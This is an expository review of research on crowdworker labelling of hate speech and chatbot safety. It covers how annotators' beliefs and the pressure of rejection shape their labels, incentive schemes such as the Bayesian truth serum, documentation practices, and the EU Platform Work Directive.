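*Annotators with Attitudes* (Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2021) found that workers' personal beliefs predicted their labels quite well, which would not happen if every worker gave the same expected label. In the study, 641 American workers on Mechanical Turk rated how offensive and how racist 15 posts were, then answered questions about their attitudes. Workers who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs rated anti-Black posts as less racist (a correlation of −0.57). So did workers who believed more strongly in the freedom to say offensive things (−0.47), while those who believed more strongly that hate speech does harm rated the posts as more racist (0.53).

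A correlation of −0.57 means scores on the racist-beliefs scale account for about a third of the variation in the ratings. Some workers may have adjusted their answers about their attitudes to fit the ratings they had just given. In a second study, which was closer to ordinary labelling, 173 workers rated 571 posts, with six workers per post. Workers with more racist beliefs again gave anti-Black posts lower ratings.

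These workers had less reason than most to guess what the requester wanted, because Sap and colleagues sought readers' own perceptions and deliberately gave no definition of toxicity. The results show that workers' beliefs affect their labels when a requester invites those beliefs, as descriptive tasks are meant to do. They are weaker evidence about workers who have a definition to apply and expect a requester to check their answers.

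In *Disentangling Perceptions of Offensiveness* (2024), Davani, Díaz and colleagues tested whether a definition would make people's ratings more similar. They had 4,309 participants in 21 countries each rate 40 social media comments. Half the participants read a sentence defining extremely offensive language as profanity or rudeness meant to insult a person or group. Ratings differed less between world regions among those who read the definition, but the differences remained significant. This fits the experiment by Röttger and colleagues, in which a one-sentence definition did little to produce agreement.

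Region and country together explained only 3.6 per cent of the variation in ratings, while differences between individuals explained 39.5 per cent. Moral values accounted for part of the individual variation. People who cared more than their compatriots about protecting others from harm gave slightly higher ratings, by 0.14 points on a five-point scale for each extra point on the questionnaire. The 39.5 per cent also includes habits unrelated to morality, such as a reluctance to use the top of a rating scale.

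Workers' beliefs may also affect the tools that platforms use. Sap and colleagues compared their workers' ratings with scores from Perspective API, a widely used program for detecting toxic comments. For anti-Black posts, the program's scores were closer to the ratings of workers with more racist beliefs.

### Whose judgements are missing

Differences between people matter more when the labellers don't represent the users. In *Whose Judgments Count?*, Chen and Lee (2026) analysed 501,540 judgements by 16,221 American Mechanical Turk workers on 102,463 comments from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan. The workers rated how toxic each comment was, then chose whether a site should allow it, remove it or decide by context.

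Women chose removal 33 per cent of the time and men 30 per cent when judging the same comments. Asian workers chose it 39 per cent of the time, Black workers 35 per cent and Hispanic workers 33 per cent, while white workers chose it less often than any of these three groups. Lesbian, gay and bisexual workers chose removal slightly more often than others (33 per cent against 31).

Chen and Lee then simulated teams of 20 moderators. For each comment, the simulation picked one team member who had rated it and followed that person's decision. They measured how much this moderation reduced the toxicity that each group of users perceived. When men's share of the team rose from 10 to 90 per cent, the reduction for women fell from 22.5 to 12 per cent. A team that matched the demographics of Reddit's moderators reduced perceived toxicity by 15.0 per cent for men and 12.1 per cent for women. With a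 team that matched the US population, the reductions were 14.9 per cent for men and 17.5 per cent for women.

Matching the team to the population did not help everyone equally. Black users got the smallest reduction of any racial group, between 10.6 and 13.5 per cent, in all four realistic teams that Chen and Lee tried. Lesbian, gay and bisexual users got less protection than other users until they made up more than about 40 per cent of the team.

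The simulation's design could explain part of this pattern. Each comment had only about five ratings, so a moderator's own toxicity score could make up much of her group's average. Unless the calculation leaves her score out, removing what she dislikes will automatically help her group. Chen and Lee also tried rules that combined several moderators' votes, using a statistical model to estimate how people would judge comments they had not seen. These rules mostly avoided the problem, and they still favoured groups with more seats on the team, but the results depend on the model's estimates.

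It is also unclear how strongly pressure affected the original judgements. Suppose half the men and half the women set aside their own view and submitted the same guess about what the researchers wanted. The gap between men and women would then be half what it would have been if everyone had answered sincerely. A three-point gap could therefore mean that the sincere gap was three points and nobody guessed, or that it was six points and half the workers guessed. Pressure could also create a gap if women had more to lose from a rejection and chose removal more often because they thought the researchers wanted it. Chen and Lee's models account for age, education and politics, but not for approval ratings or how much workers needed the money.

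### The rules that raters apply

Comparing groups doesn't reveal what rule any one person is following. Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, tried to infer each person's rule from the labels alone. Their human data came from an existing dataset in which 123 people each judged whether a chatbot's replies were safe in the same 350 conversations. Judging chatbot replies raises much the same problem as moderation.

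The researchers listed features of each conversation, such as "the user asks for advice" or "the model changes the subject". For each rater, a program then searched for combinations of features that predicted the answer "unsafe". To check the method, they told one copy of an older OpenAI model to treat weapons as safe and another to treat drugs as safe. The rules the program learned from the two copies' labels reflected this difference.

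Some human raters marked a conversation "unsafe" because the user had said something harmful, although the instructions asked only about the chatbot's reply. Others marked it "unsafe" when the chatbot changed the subject without refusing, or asked a friendly follow-up question about a harmful topic. Experts had labelled such replies safe, but Oesterling and colleagues thought these raters had a point, because the instructions didn't settle either case.

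The researchers also compared groups of raters. In one conversation, a user claimed that the Earth is flat and surrounded by a wall of ice. The chatbot replied kindly about the wonders of nature and asked about Mount Everest. Millennials tended to consider this unsafe, while older raters were more likely to accept it. For most groups, the researchers found rules that picked out conversations the group considered unsafe but the overall majority considered safe. A classifier trained on majority labels would not learn those rules.

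Oesterling and colleagues acknowledge that their method reveals what raters disagree about "but not why". A rater who marks every conversation with a hostile user "unsafe" may have misread the task, or may think a safety team wants many "unsafe" labels. The method would learn the same rule in either case. It could help tell these explanations apart if the same people labelled some conversations for guaranteed pay and others at risk of rejection. A rule that appeared only when they could lose money would probably be a response to that risk.

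### Disagreement without a rating to protect

*IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (Chance, Pattichis and colleagues, 2026) found very low agreement in a study of reclaimed slurs, which are insults that some members of the targeted group now use among themselves with pride or affection. The participants were probably careful and under little pressure to conform, so low agreement doesn't necessarily mean that workers are careless or ignoring such pressure.

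The 21 labellers were Black, LGBTQIA+ or women, and the researchers recruited them through networks such as Black in AI and Queer in AI. Each received 100 posts containing a slur used against a community they belonged to. They had about two weeks, could leave a question blank, and received a $45 gift card for completing the work.

Alpha averaged 0.15 for posts with the f-word, 0.06 for the n-word and 0.21 for the b-word. On whether a moderation system should report the post as hate speech, no group had an alpha above 0.25. Hettiachchi and colleagues' Mechanical Turk workers had values in much the same range. One post said that certain women "want a lemonade moment so bad". One labeller took this as a reference to Beyoncé, while another thought it was nonsense, and they gave opposite labels for its context.

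Honest people from the same community can therefore disagree about as much as crowd workers do. But Chance and colleagues had no comparison group under threat of rejection, so they can't show whether such a threat would have raised agreement. Only six or nine people labelled each set of posts. The labellers also received no training and found some questions confusing, so not all of the disagreement reflects different views of hate speech.

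Labellers of the b-word posts skipped almost 12 per cent of the required questions. One did so because some posts contained slurs against groups the labeller did not belong to. If a crowdwork form had required an answer to every question before submission, these blanks would have become labels, and workers with no view might well have chosen the label they expected the requester to want.

### How workers can defer and still disagree

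None of the three 2026 studies varied the risk of rejection or asked people which label they thought the researchers wanted, so the studies can't separate sincere disagreement from the effects of pay and review. Still, the evidence that beliefs affect labels is compatible with the interviews in which workers said they put the requester first.

Suppose a dataset has 100 posts, and 20 of them come with a strong clue about which label the requester wants. Every worker follows the clue, so they all mark the same ten posts "hateful" and the other ten "not hateful". The instructions leave the remaining 80 posts open, so workers use their own judgement and split evenly on each one. Alpha for the whole dataset is about 0.2, which is typical of hate-speech data. Workers' beliefs could predict their labels on those 80 posts, even though everyone gave the expected label whenever they could tell what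 it was.

Beliefs can also influence workers' guesses about the requester, because workers tend to expect the requester to react as they do. A worker who cares only about getting paid could therefore still submit labels that match her politics. The political differences in accuracy that Hettiachchi and colleagues found could come from workers who stood by their opinions or from workers who assumed the requester shared them. Some labels may reflect neither, since a fifth of the workers Huang and colleagues surveyed said offensive content might lead them to answer untruthfully.

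If workers defer when they have a clue to what the requester wants, their beliefs should predict their labels less well as the clues get stronger. Davani and colleagues found smaller regional differences among people who had a definition, which fits this prediction. But a definition could also reduce those differences by helping people who are honestly trying to apply it. A better test would keep the instructions the same and change only what workers lose when they disagree with the requester.

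### What documentation would have to record

Someone who downloads a finished dataset usually can't run that test, but good documentation would at least show how much pressure the workers were under. A requester can record something about each part of the choice model: the pay, what workers lose when an answer is rejected, how much acceptance depends on the answer, and how easily workers could guess which answer would be accepted. The table compares what two of the studies reported.

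| What to record | Why a user needs it | Röttger and colleagues | Balagopalan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact question, guidelines and examples | To see whether the task asked for an opinion and how easily workers could guess the expected label | Full prompts and guidelines | Prompts for every version |
| Pay | To see what workers lost by slowing down or by having a label rejected | At least £16 an hour | At least $12 an hour as a target |
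| Rejection rule | To see whether an honest label could cost money | Not in the data statement | Failed attention checks, given as an example |
| Approval filter | To see who could take part and what they had to protect | Not in the data statement | Above 98% |

The exact question workers were asked matters because a summary of it can mislead. Balagopalan and colleagues call their questions about a comment's contents "descriptive", but they use the word differently from Röttger and colleagues and would apply it to both of Röttger's kinds of task, including the one with detailed guidelines. A user who reads only that a dataset is "descriptive" won't know whether its workers gave opinions or applied a definition. Balagopalan and colleagues ask dataset makers to publish their prompts and say which uses the labels suit.

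The rejection rule is probably the most important entry, because it determines whether workers can lose anything by disagreeing about a joke. Dataset makers can easily leave it out, and users can't safely assume that a missing rule means there was no risk. Denton and colleagues cite a 2015 survey by Janine Berg in which 94 per cent of crowd workers had had work rejected or gone unpaid, so most workers would have known it could happen.

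A requester should also report how many submissions it rejected and what happened to them. Balagopalan and colleagues put rejected jobs back on the platform for other workers. This replaces careless workers when submissions are rejected for failed attention checks. But if the rejections were based on gold questions about disputed jokes, it would replace workers who disagreed with the gold answers, and the finished dataset would contain no record of them.

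Dataset users can learn from an approval filter who could take part, but not how close each worker was to the cutoff. They would learn more from the range of workers' ratings and the typical number of approved tasks per worker.

Users also need to know some details of the design to interpret the agreement figures. Röttger and colleagues state that, besides choosing hard tweets, they put ten men and ten women in each group to encourage disagreement. A user who didn't know this might compare their low kappa for opinions with the figure for an ordinary dataset and conclude that their workers were unusually bad.

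Denton and colleagues recommend publishing each person's labels and summary figures on who the labellers were, as well as the majority answer. *CrowdWorkSheets* (2022), which they later wrote with two other researchers, also concerns the identities behind crowdsourced labels. Individual labels would be more useful if the requester kept them in order and marked when each rejection arrived. A user could then see whether someone who had been marking sexist jokes "not hateful" switched to "hateful" straight after a rejection, which a file of majority labels would hide. The switch wouldn't prove that the worker was overriding their own judgement, since they might simply have learned the definition.

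Such records are hard to recreate later. Chen and Lee's 2026 analysis used judgements from a dataset published in 2021, and the platform where workers made them has since closed. Researchers may keep using Mechanical Turk labels for years, and a requester who did not record the rejection rule at the time may be unable to recover it.

Even complete records would show only the pressure on workers, not how many gave in to it. In the example with ten workers, publishing every individual label would still show nine "harmless" labels, including those from the three workers who privately disagreed. To identify those three, the requester would also have to collect workers' own and expected labels separately and publish both.

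## Ways to pay and review workers that protect honest labels

If requesters asked workers for both their own label and the expected one, workers could answer truthfully without risk only if they lost nothing by disagreeing with the expected label. Requesters control most of that loss. In the choice model, a worker gains nothing by giving the expected label if A and B are equal, that is, if the requester accepts labels that contradict the answer key as readily as labels that match it.

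### Paying for labels that look wrong

The simplest way to close the gap between A and B is to pay for every label a worker gives in good faith, as Hakimi and colleagues did for their TikTok comments. The requester will then pay for some careless work too, but can leave it out of the dataset. In an order of 10,000 labels at 5 cents each, if one in ten is careless, the requester wastes $50 of the $500 and spends about $55 more on replacements.

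Guaranteed pay does not help much if a worker still loses her next job for disagreeing. Suppose a requester pays everyone but invites back only the workers who matched the answer key. The others are paid for their labels but lose future earnings, which are by far the larger amount in the costly-rejection examples. Requesters therefore also have to ignore workers' opinions when deciding whom to invite back.

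Rothschild and colleagues found that many requesters did the opposite. Some treated the most common label as correct and rejected work that differed from it, while others scored workers against answers they had written themselves. One requester accepted nearly everything and rejected work only when "someone deliberately tries to poison the data". The interviewers recruited many of the 52 requesters through forums and personal contacts, so the interviews can't show how common each policy was.

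Requesters can ask factual questions about a post to catch careless workers without testing their opinions. After the woman-driver post, they might ask which part of a car the writer mentions. Anyone who has read the post will answer "bumper", whatever they think of the joke. One requester tried to write checks that a worker could fail only by "literally not reading". Another combined so many checks that workers called the requester an "evil genius".

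Factual questions separate careless workers from careful ones much better than disputed jokes do. The earlier check built on five disputed jokes failed more than a third of honest workers. Suppose a check instead uses five factual questions with four options each, and workers must get at least four right. Someone who clicks at random will pass 1.6 per cent of the time, while a careful worker with a 98 per cent chance of getting each question right will pass 99.6 per cent of the time. But a worker who pastes every post into a chatbot will also pass easily.

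Some requesters also distrusted workers who kept choosing the same option. That suspicion makes more sense for surveys than for moderation. If 5 per cent of posts are hateful, even a perfect labeller has a 36 per cent chance of marking all 20 posts in a batch "not hateful".

A paid trial lets the requester choose workers before the main job begins. The requester pays and approves everyone who finishes the trial, so failing it doesn't lower a worker's approval rating. In a prescriptive task, the trial can include questions whose answers are in the guidelines, such as whether football fans count as a protected group. In a descriptive task, it should test only reading and attention, because a test of opinions would select people who think like the requester.

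Trying out 100 people on 20 posts each costs $100 at 5 cents a label and also lets the requester measure how long the work takes. Among requesters who told Rothschild and colleagues how they had estimated that time, 12 had made a rough guess, nine had timed members of their own lab and three had run a formal pilot with workers.

The case for guaranteed pay rests mainly on reasoning about incentives. Mummolo and Peterson's experiments support it indirectly, because knowing what the researchers expected changed Mechanical Turk workers' answers only when a bonus depended on giving the expected answer.

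### Paying for surprisingly common answers

Guaranteed pay removes a reason to hide an opinion, but workers can collect it without thinking hard about the post. A bonus for agreeing with other workers might encourage more thought, but it gives people with minority opinions a reason to hide them even when everyone else is honest.

Suppose workers know from experience that either 40 per cent or only 10 per cent of people find a joke like the woman-driver post hateful, and that the two cases are equally likely. A worker who finds it hateful can treat her own reaction as evidence, which raises her estimate of the chance of the 40 per cent case to 80 per cent (0.4 ÷ (0.4 + 0.1)). She therefore expects 34 per cent of workers to share her view (0.8 × 40 + 0.2 × 10). If she gets a 5-cent bonus for matching another worker, chosen at random, she can expect to earn 1.7 cents on average by answering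 "hateful" and 3.3 cents by answering "not hateful".

In 2004 Drazen Prelec of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology proposed a bonus without this flaw, which he called the Bayesian Truth Serum. Each worker gives her own label and predicts what share of the others will choose each label. She scores well if her label turns out to be more common than workers predicted:

label score = ln(share who chose the label ÷ average predicted share)

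The average here is the geometric mean, which is the nth root of n predictions multiplied together.

The scheme works because people who hold an opinion tend to expect it to be more common than other people do. The worker who finds the joke hateful predicts that 34 per cent will say so, while a worker who finds it harmless predicts 22 per cent by the same reasoning. If 40 per cent of workers do find it hateful, the average prediction is 26.2 per cent. The label "hateful" then scores ln(40 ÷ 26.2), or 0.42, although most workers chose the other one. Workers don't know which case is true, so each has to weigh both:

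| Label | Score if 40% find it hateful | Score if 10% find it hateful | Expected score for a worker who finds it hateful | Expected score for a worker who finds it harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Hateful" | 0.42 | −0.83 | 0.17 | −0.33 |
| "Not hateful" | −0.20 | 0.16 | −0.12 | 0.02 |

Both workers expect to score more by telling the truth. A second score rewards accurate predictions, so that workers report their predictions honestly too. For each label, the requester multiplies the actual share by ln(predicted share ÷ actual share), then adds the results. The highest possible score is zero, for a perfect prediction. If 40 per cent find the joke hateful, a worker who predicted 34 per cent loses 0.01 points and one who predicted 22 per cent loses 0.08.

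Prelec proved that honesty is a worker's best strategy if everyone else is honest. The proof assumes a very large group of workers who care only about their average earnings and start with the same beliefs about the population. It also assumes that workers who hold the same opinion draw the same conclusion from it about what everyone else thinks.

Content moderation fits these assumptions poorly. Three labels per post are too few to show how common an opinion is. Some workers also know that others will miss hate they recognise themselves. Someone who recognises "Clean the cockroaches" as an attack on Tigrayans may expect hardly any others to notice, and expect the others to predict hardly any "hateful" labels. Neither label would then be surprisingly common, so the honest one would earn little or nothing extra.

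Dishonest labeling can also be stable. If a hint leads all the workers to answer "hateful" and to predict that everyone else will too, they all score zero, which is only about 0.06 points below the average for honest workers in the example.

The bonus would also have to outweigh any threat of rejection. In the earlier example, a worker who found the joke harmless could gain 29.5 cents by giving the "hateful" label she thought the requester wanted. With the truth serum, an honest label is worth 0.35 points more to her than a dishonest one. The requester would therefore have to pay about 85 cents a point to offset that gain on a 5-cent label. It would be far cheaper to stop rejecting honest answers.

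A simpler scheme, the peer truth serum, needs no predictions. It pays a worker for giving the same label as one other worker, and pays more when that label is usually rare. In the example, 25 per cent of labels would be "hateful" on average. If the requester divides 1 cent by each label's usual share, two workers who match on "hateful" earn 4 cents each, and two who match on "not hateful" earn 1.33 cents each. A worker who finds the joke hateful expects 1.36 cents for labelling it honestly and 0.88 cents for lying. A worker who finds it harmless expects 1.04 cents for labelling it honestly and 0.88 cents for lying.

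*Incentives to Counter Bias in Human Computation* reports experiments in which this scheme corrected workers' shared biases and raised accuracy by up to 80 per cent. To use it for moderation, a requester would need a good estimate of how common each label usually is.

Prelec's scheme has also worked with real people, though mostly on questions with a checkable answer. In *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum*, researchers asked people which brand names and scientific terms they recognised. A third of the items were invented so that the researchers could detect false claims. People claimed to recognise fewer of the invented items when their pay depended on their truth-serum score.

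In *Designing Incentives for Inexpert Human Raters*, Shaw, Horton and Chen (2011) had Mechanical Turk workers answer questions about a website's content under the truth serum or other financial and social incentives. Workers were more accurate when they had money at stake and had to think about how others would answer. The truth serum had this effect, but so did a penalty for disagreeing with other workers. Most of the other incentives made no clear difference.

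Careful workers will mostly agree about what a website contains, so the experiment is good evidence that such incentives get people to work carefully. It is much weaker evidence that the incentives get people to give their honest opinions about a disputed joke.

Predictions also take time, so the requester would have to raise the piece rate to keep hourly pay the same. Few workers will check the logarithms, so most will have to trust the requester's claim that honest answers earn more.

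### Asking for two labels, or for reasons

A form can also ask workers for both their own view and their reading of the policy. For the woman-driver post, a worker could enter "not hateful" under "my view" and "hateful" under "what the policy says". The requester would score only the second answer, checking it against the guidelines. Someone like Gonzalo, who saw hatred in "kick the latinos out" but thought the requester did not, could then record both judgements. The requester could also see where the policy conflicts with workers' views by looking at posts on which many of them gave two different answers.

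The extra question takes a few seconds per post. Some workers on a piece rate will save that time by copying one answer into both boxes, so matching answers don't prove that a worker agrees with the policy. Workers who have lost pay over their opinions may also doubt the promise not to score the first box. Guaranteed payment would make that promise easier to believe.

Asking workers to explain their labels takes much longer, but it can help a requester tell a considered disagreement from a careless click. In *Label from Somewhere* (Arzberger, Offerman and colleagues, 2026), 30 Prolific workers rated the fairness of two advertisements, one for a secretary and one for beauty products, and highlighted the passages that had influenced them. They then linked each passage to some part of their background, such as gender or class, and explained the connection. Five of them later gave hour-long interviews.

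Their reasons showed differences that a rating alone would hide. The beauty advertisement promised "the flawless fairness you truly deserve". One woman said this made her feel good because she was unhappy with her skin, while another took it to mean she was not pretty enough. A third called the secretary's job "very fair", then noticed while explaining her rating that the job required native English speakers and might exclude fluent bilingual people.

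Writing down a reason can therefore change a judgement as well as record it. The study had no comparison group that gave only ratings, so it can't show whether the exercise made workers more honest. Some workers wrote very little, and one man explained a passage with the single word "Women". Arzberger and colleagues also thought some of the reflection was performative, so workers may write the reasons they think a requester wants, just as they may choose the label they think is expected.

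The task took 32 minutes on average, including exercises that prepared workers to think about their identity. At the study's rate of £9 an hour, that is about £2.40 per text. Some workers also found it emotionally difficult. One man found it upsetting to remember his childhood, a white woman felt guilty about her advantages, and another woman was uneasy about sharing personal details until she learned that Prolific would not pass them on.

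In *Activating the Annotator*, Munir, Mothilal and Ahmed (2026) asked 104 Prolific workers to rate the harm of ten posts containing ambiguous hate speech about immigration, religion or gender, and to write at least 50 words about each post. Before they started, 60 of the workers read a short scene about a public dispute and discussed it with a chatbot, which asked about their own experiences. A language model turned each conversation into a first-person summary that the worker could consult while rating. The other 44 workers skipped this stage and served as a comparison group.

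| | With the conversation | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Average harm rating, from 1 to 5 | 3.12 | 2.78 |
| Posts rated "clearly harmful" | 17.3% | 9.5% |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.066 | 0.111 |
| Sampled explanations that drew on the worker's own experience or knowledge | 50.8% | 20.8% |
| Median length of session | 51.4 minutes | 43.8 minutes |

Workers who had talked about their experiences saw more harm and agreed less with each other. Munir and colleagues argue that the conversation brought out honest differences in how workers read the content. They acknowledge that workers might instead have guessed that the researchers wanted to find harm, but count the fall in agreement as evidence against this. That evidence is not strong, because agreement would also fall if only some workers acted on such a guess.

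The results by topic are more useful. For posts about religion, the average rating rose from 2.53 to 3.33 and the spread hardly changed, which fits either explanation. For posts about gender, the average barely moved, from 2.94 to 2.88, but the ratings became more spread out. A shared guess that the researchers wanted to find harm would not explain the wider spread. But each topic had at most ten posts, and the researchers had chosen posts that people with different backgrounds were likely to read differently.

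The conversation added about eight minutes to a session, or roughly 2 Canadian dollars per worker at the lowest rate the researchers paid. They suggest holding it once and reusing the summary in later jobs. Most of the cost came from the written explanations and other stages that both groups completed. Without the conversation, a session still took more than four minutes per post, or about 1.10 Canadian dollars per label. At that price, a requester would probably ask for written explanations only on the posts workers disagree about most.

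Several workers told the chatbot about discrimination, insecure immigration status or religious hostility. Munir and colleagues limited the conversation to five turns and did not press anyone who gave short answers about sensitive subjects, but they still regard this emotional labour as a burden on workers. They also point out that quality checks based on agreement would penalise the differences the method brings out. If a requester asked workers to draw on their own lives and then rejected the minority view, workers would be punished for doing what they were asked to do.

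### Warnings and the freedom to stop

A worker who finds the posts upsetting may click through them just to finish. A content warning lets her decline the job before starting, and partial pay lets her stop partway without losing what she has earned. One requester interviewed for *Locating Risk* (Qian, Shaw and colleagues, 2025) noticed more short, vague answers after failing to warn workers properly.

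The 23 requesters in those interviews had no common standard for warnings. One thought an honest description of the task was enough, while others named the type of content or the emotions it might provoke. Another assumed crowd workers had already seen worse online. One learned how harmful a task could be only when a worker said it had given him post-traumatic stress disorder.

One requester told workers they could quit at any time without harming their standing, but they would lose their pay. Someone who stopped nine minutes into a ten-minute job worth $2 would lose $1.80 for work already done, so she might well click "not hateful" for the last minute instead.

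In *Worker Discretion Advised*, Qian, Suh and colleagues (2025) discussed possible designs with 11 crowd workers, 15 requesters and three people from platforms, in separate sessions. One worker had found part of a task so stressful that she wanted to skip it, but felt she "had no option than to complete it". Another would give up the pay for a harmful task if there was no further penalty. Several workers wanted to be paid for the part of a task they had finished. One requester agreed, and said the unfinished work would still be useful.

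Other requesters feared that warnings and filters would leave them with too few workers. A more serious problem for a moderation dataset is that the workers who leave may have different opinions from those who stay. Suppose 30 per cent of workers find sexist jokes hateful. If half of them decline the job and only a tenth of the others do, 19 per cent of the remaining workers will find the jokes hateful. The requester should therefore record how many people declined and recruit more from the groups that left.

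Workers can also take a warning as a hint about the expected answer. A worker who reads "This task contains hate speech" learns that the requester has already judged some of the posts. A platform executive in the study suggested giving odds, such as a one in 100 chance of seeing a certain kind of content. That would help workers decide whether to accept the job and show them that most posts are harmless. But the requester needs a reasonable estimate of the odds before anyone has labelled the posts.

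Workers also wanted more money for this kind of task. One reported earning about $12.50 an hour, and several suggested $30 to $50. Some requesters worried that higher pay would attract people who would otherwise protect themselves by refusing. The same executive suggested letting workers replace a harmful item with five harmless ones for the same pay. Workers could then refuse without losing pay, although the five replacements would take about a minute at ordinary labelling speeds, and the platform would need enough harmless work to offer.

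### What the law covers

The European Union's Platform Work Directive, adopted in October 2024, gives some workers a way to challenge decisions that software makes about them. According to Mondaq's *EU Platform Work Directive*, the Directive aims to bring human oversight and accountability to algorithmic management, the use of software to assign, monitor and judge work. It applies to work done in the EU, wherever the platform is headquartered. According to Internet Policy Review's *A window of opportunity at risk*, EU institutions expect it to help more than 28 million people.

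Article 10 requires a human to make any decision to suspend or close a worker's account. Article 11 requires platforms to explain decisions that an automated system makes or supports, and to give written reasons if such a decision restricts an account or refuses payment. The worker can ask for a review, and the platform must reply within two weeks. These rights also cover self-employed people, which matters because most crowd workers are contractors.

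The Directive's rules on written reasons and review should apply if a platform's own software compares a worker's labels with other people's and refuses to pay for those that differ. They probably do not apply if a requester reads the woman-driver label and rejects it personally, because the duties fall on platforms and concern automated decisions. Mechanical Turk's answer keys would have fallen between these cases, since the requester wrote the key and the platform's software applied it. A marketplace might also argue that it only connects workers with requesters and does not organise the work, which would put it outside the Directive.

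A worker who gets a review may still lose, because the Directive does not entitle her to payment for an honest opinion. The reviewer could confirm that her label differed from the answer key and that the contract allowed the rejection. She would at least get an explanation, and could find out whether she had misread the guidelines. But the explanation would also show her more precisely which label to give next time to avoid another rejection.

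The Directive's rules on employment status could make a bigger difference. Parekh and Bell's *EU Platform Work Directive* describes a rebuttable presumption of employment. The law treats a worker as an employee unless the platform proves otherwise, but only where the facts suggest that the platform directs and controls the work. An employee with an hourly wage would not lose pay over a single label, though she could still face the accuracy scores that commercial moderators described. Many crowd workers may not qualify, because requesters rather than platforms write their instructions.

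Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put the Directive into national law. In a country that missed the deadline, workers generally can't enforce it against a private platform. Germany was still drafting its law in May and had no plans to extend the rules beyond platform work, according to DLA Piper's *Germany moves forward on transposing the Platform Work Directive (update)* (2026). CMS's *From gig to guarantee*, an undated guide to the Directive, reports that Hungary had not yet taken any steps to transpose it. The Directive doesn't protect workers in Venezuela, Kenya or the United States, because they work outside the EU.

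The International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for work, has been negotiating worldwide standards. Its 2025 conference decided to aim for a binding convention and a non-binding recommendation, and left the final text to the June 2026 conference. ILO conventions normally take effect a year after two countries ratify them, and they bind only the countries that ratify. A convention from the 2026 conference therefore could not take effect before mid-2027. It would govern a requester's decision to reject a label only if a ratifying country wrote rules on rejected work into its own law.
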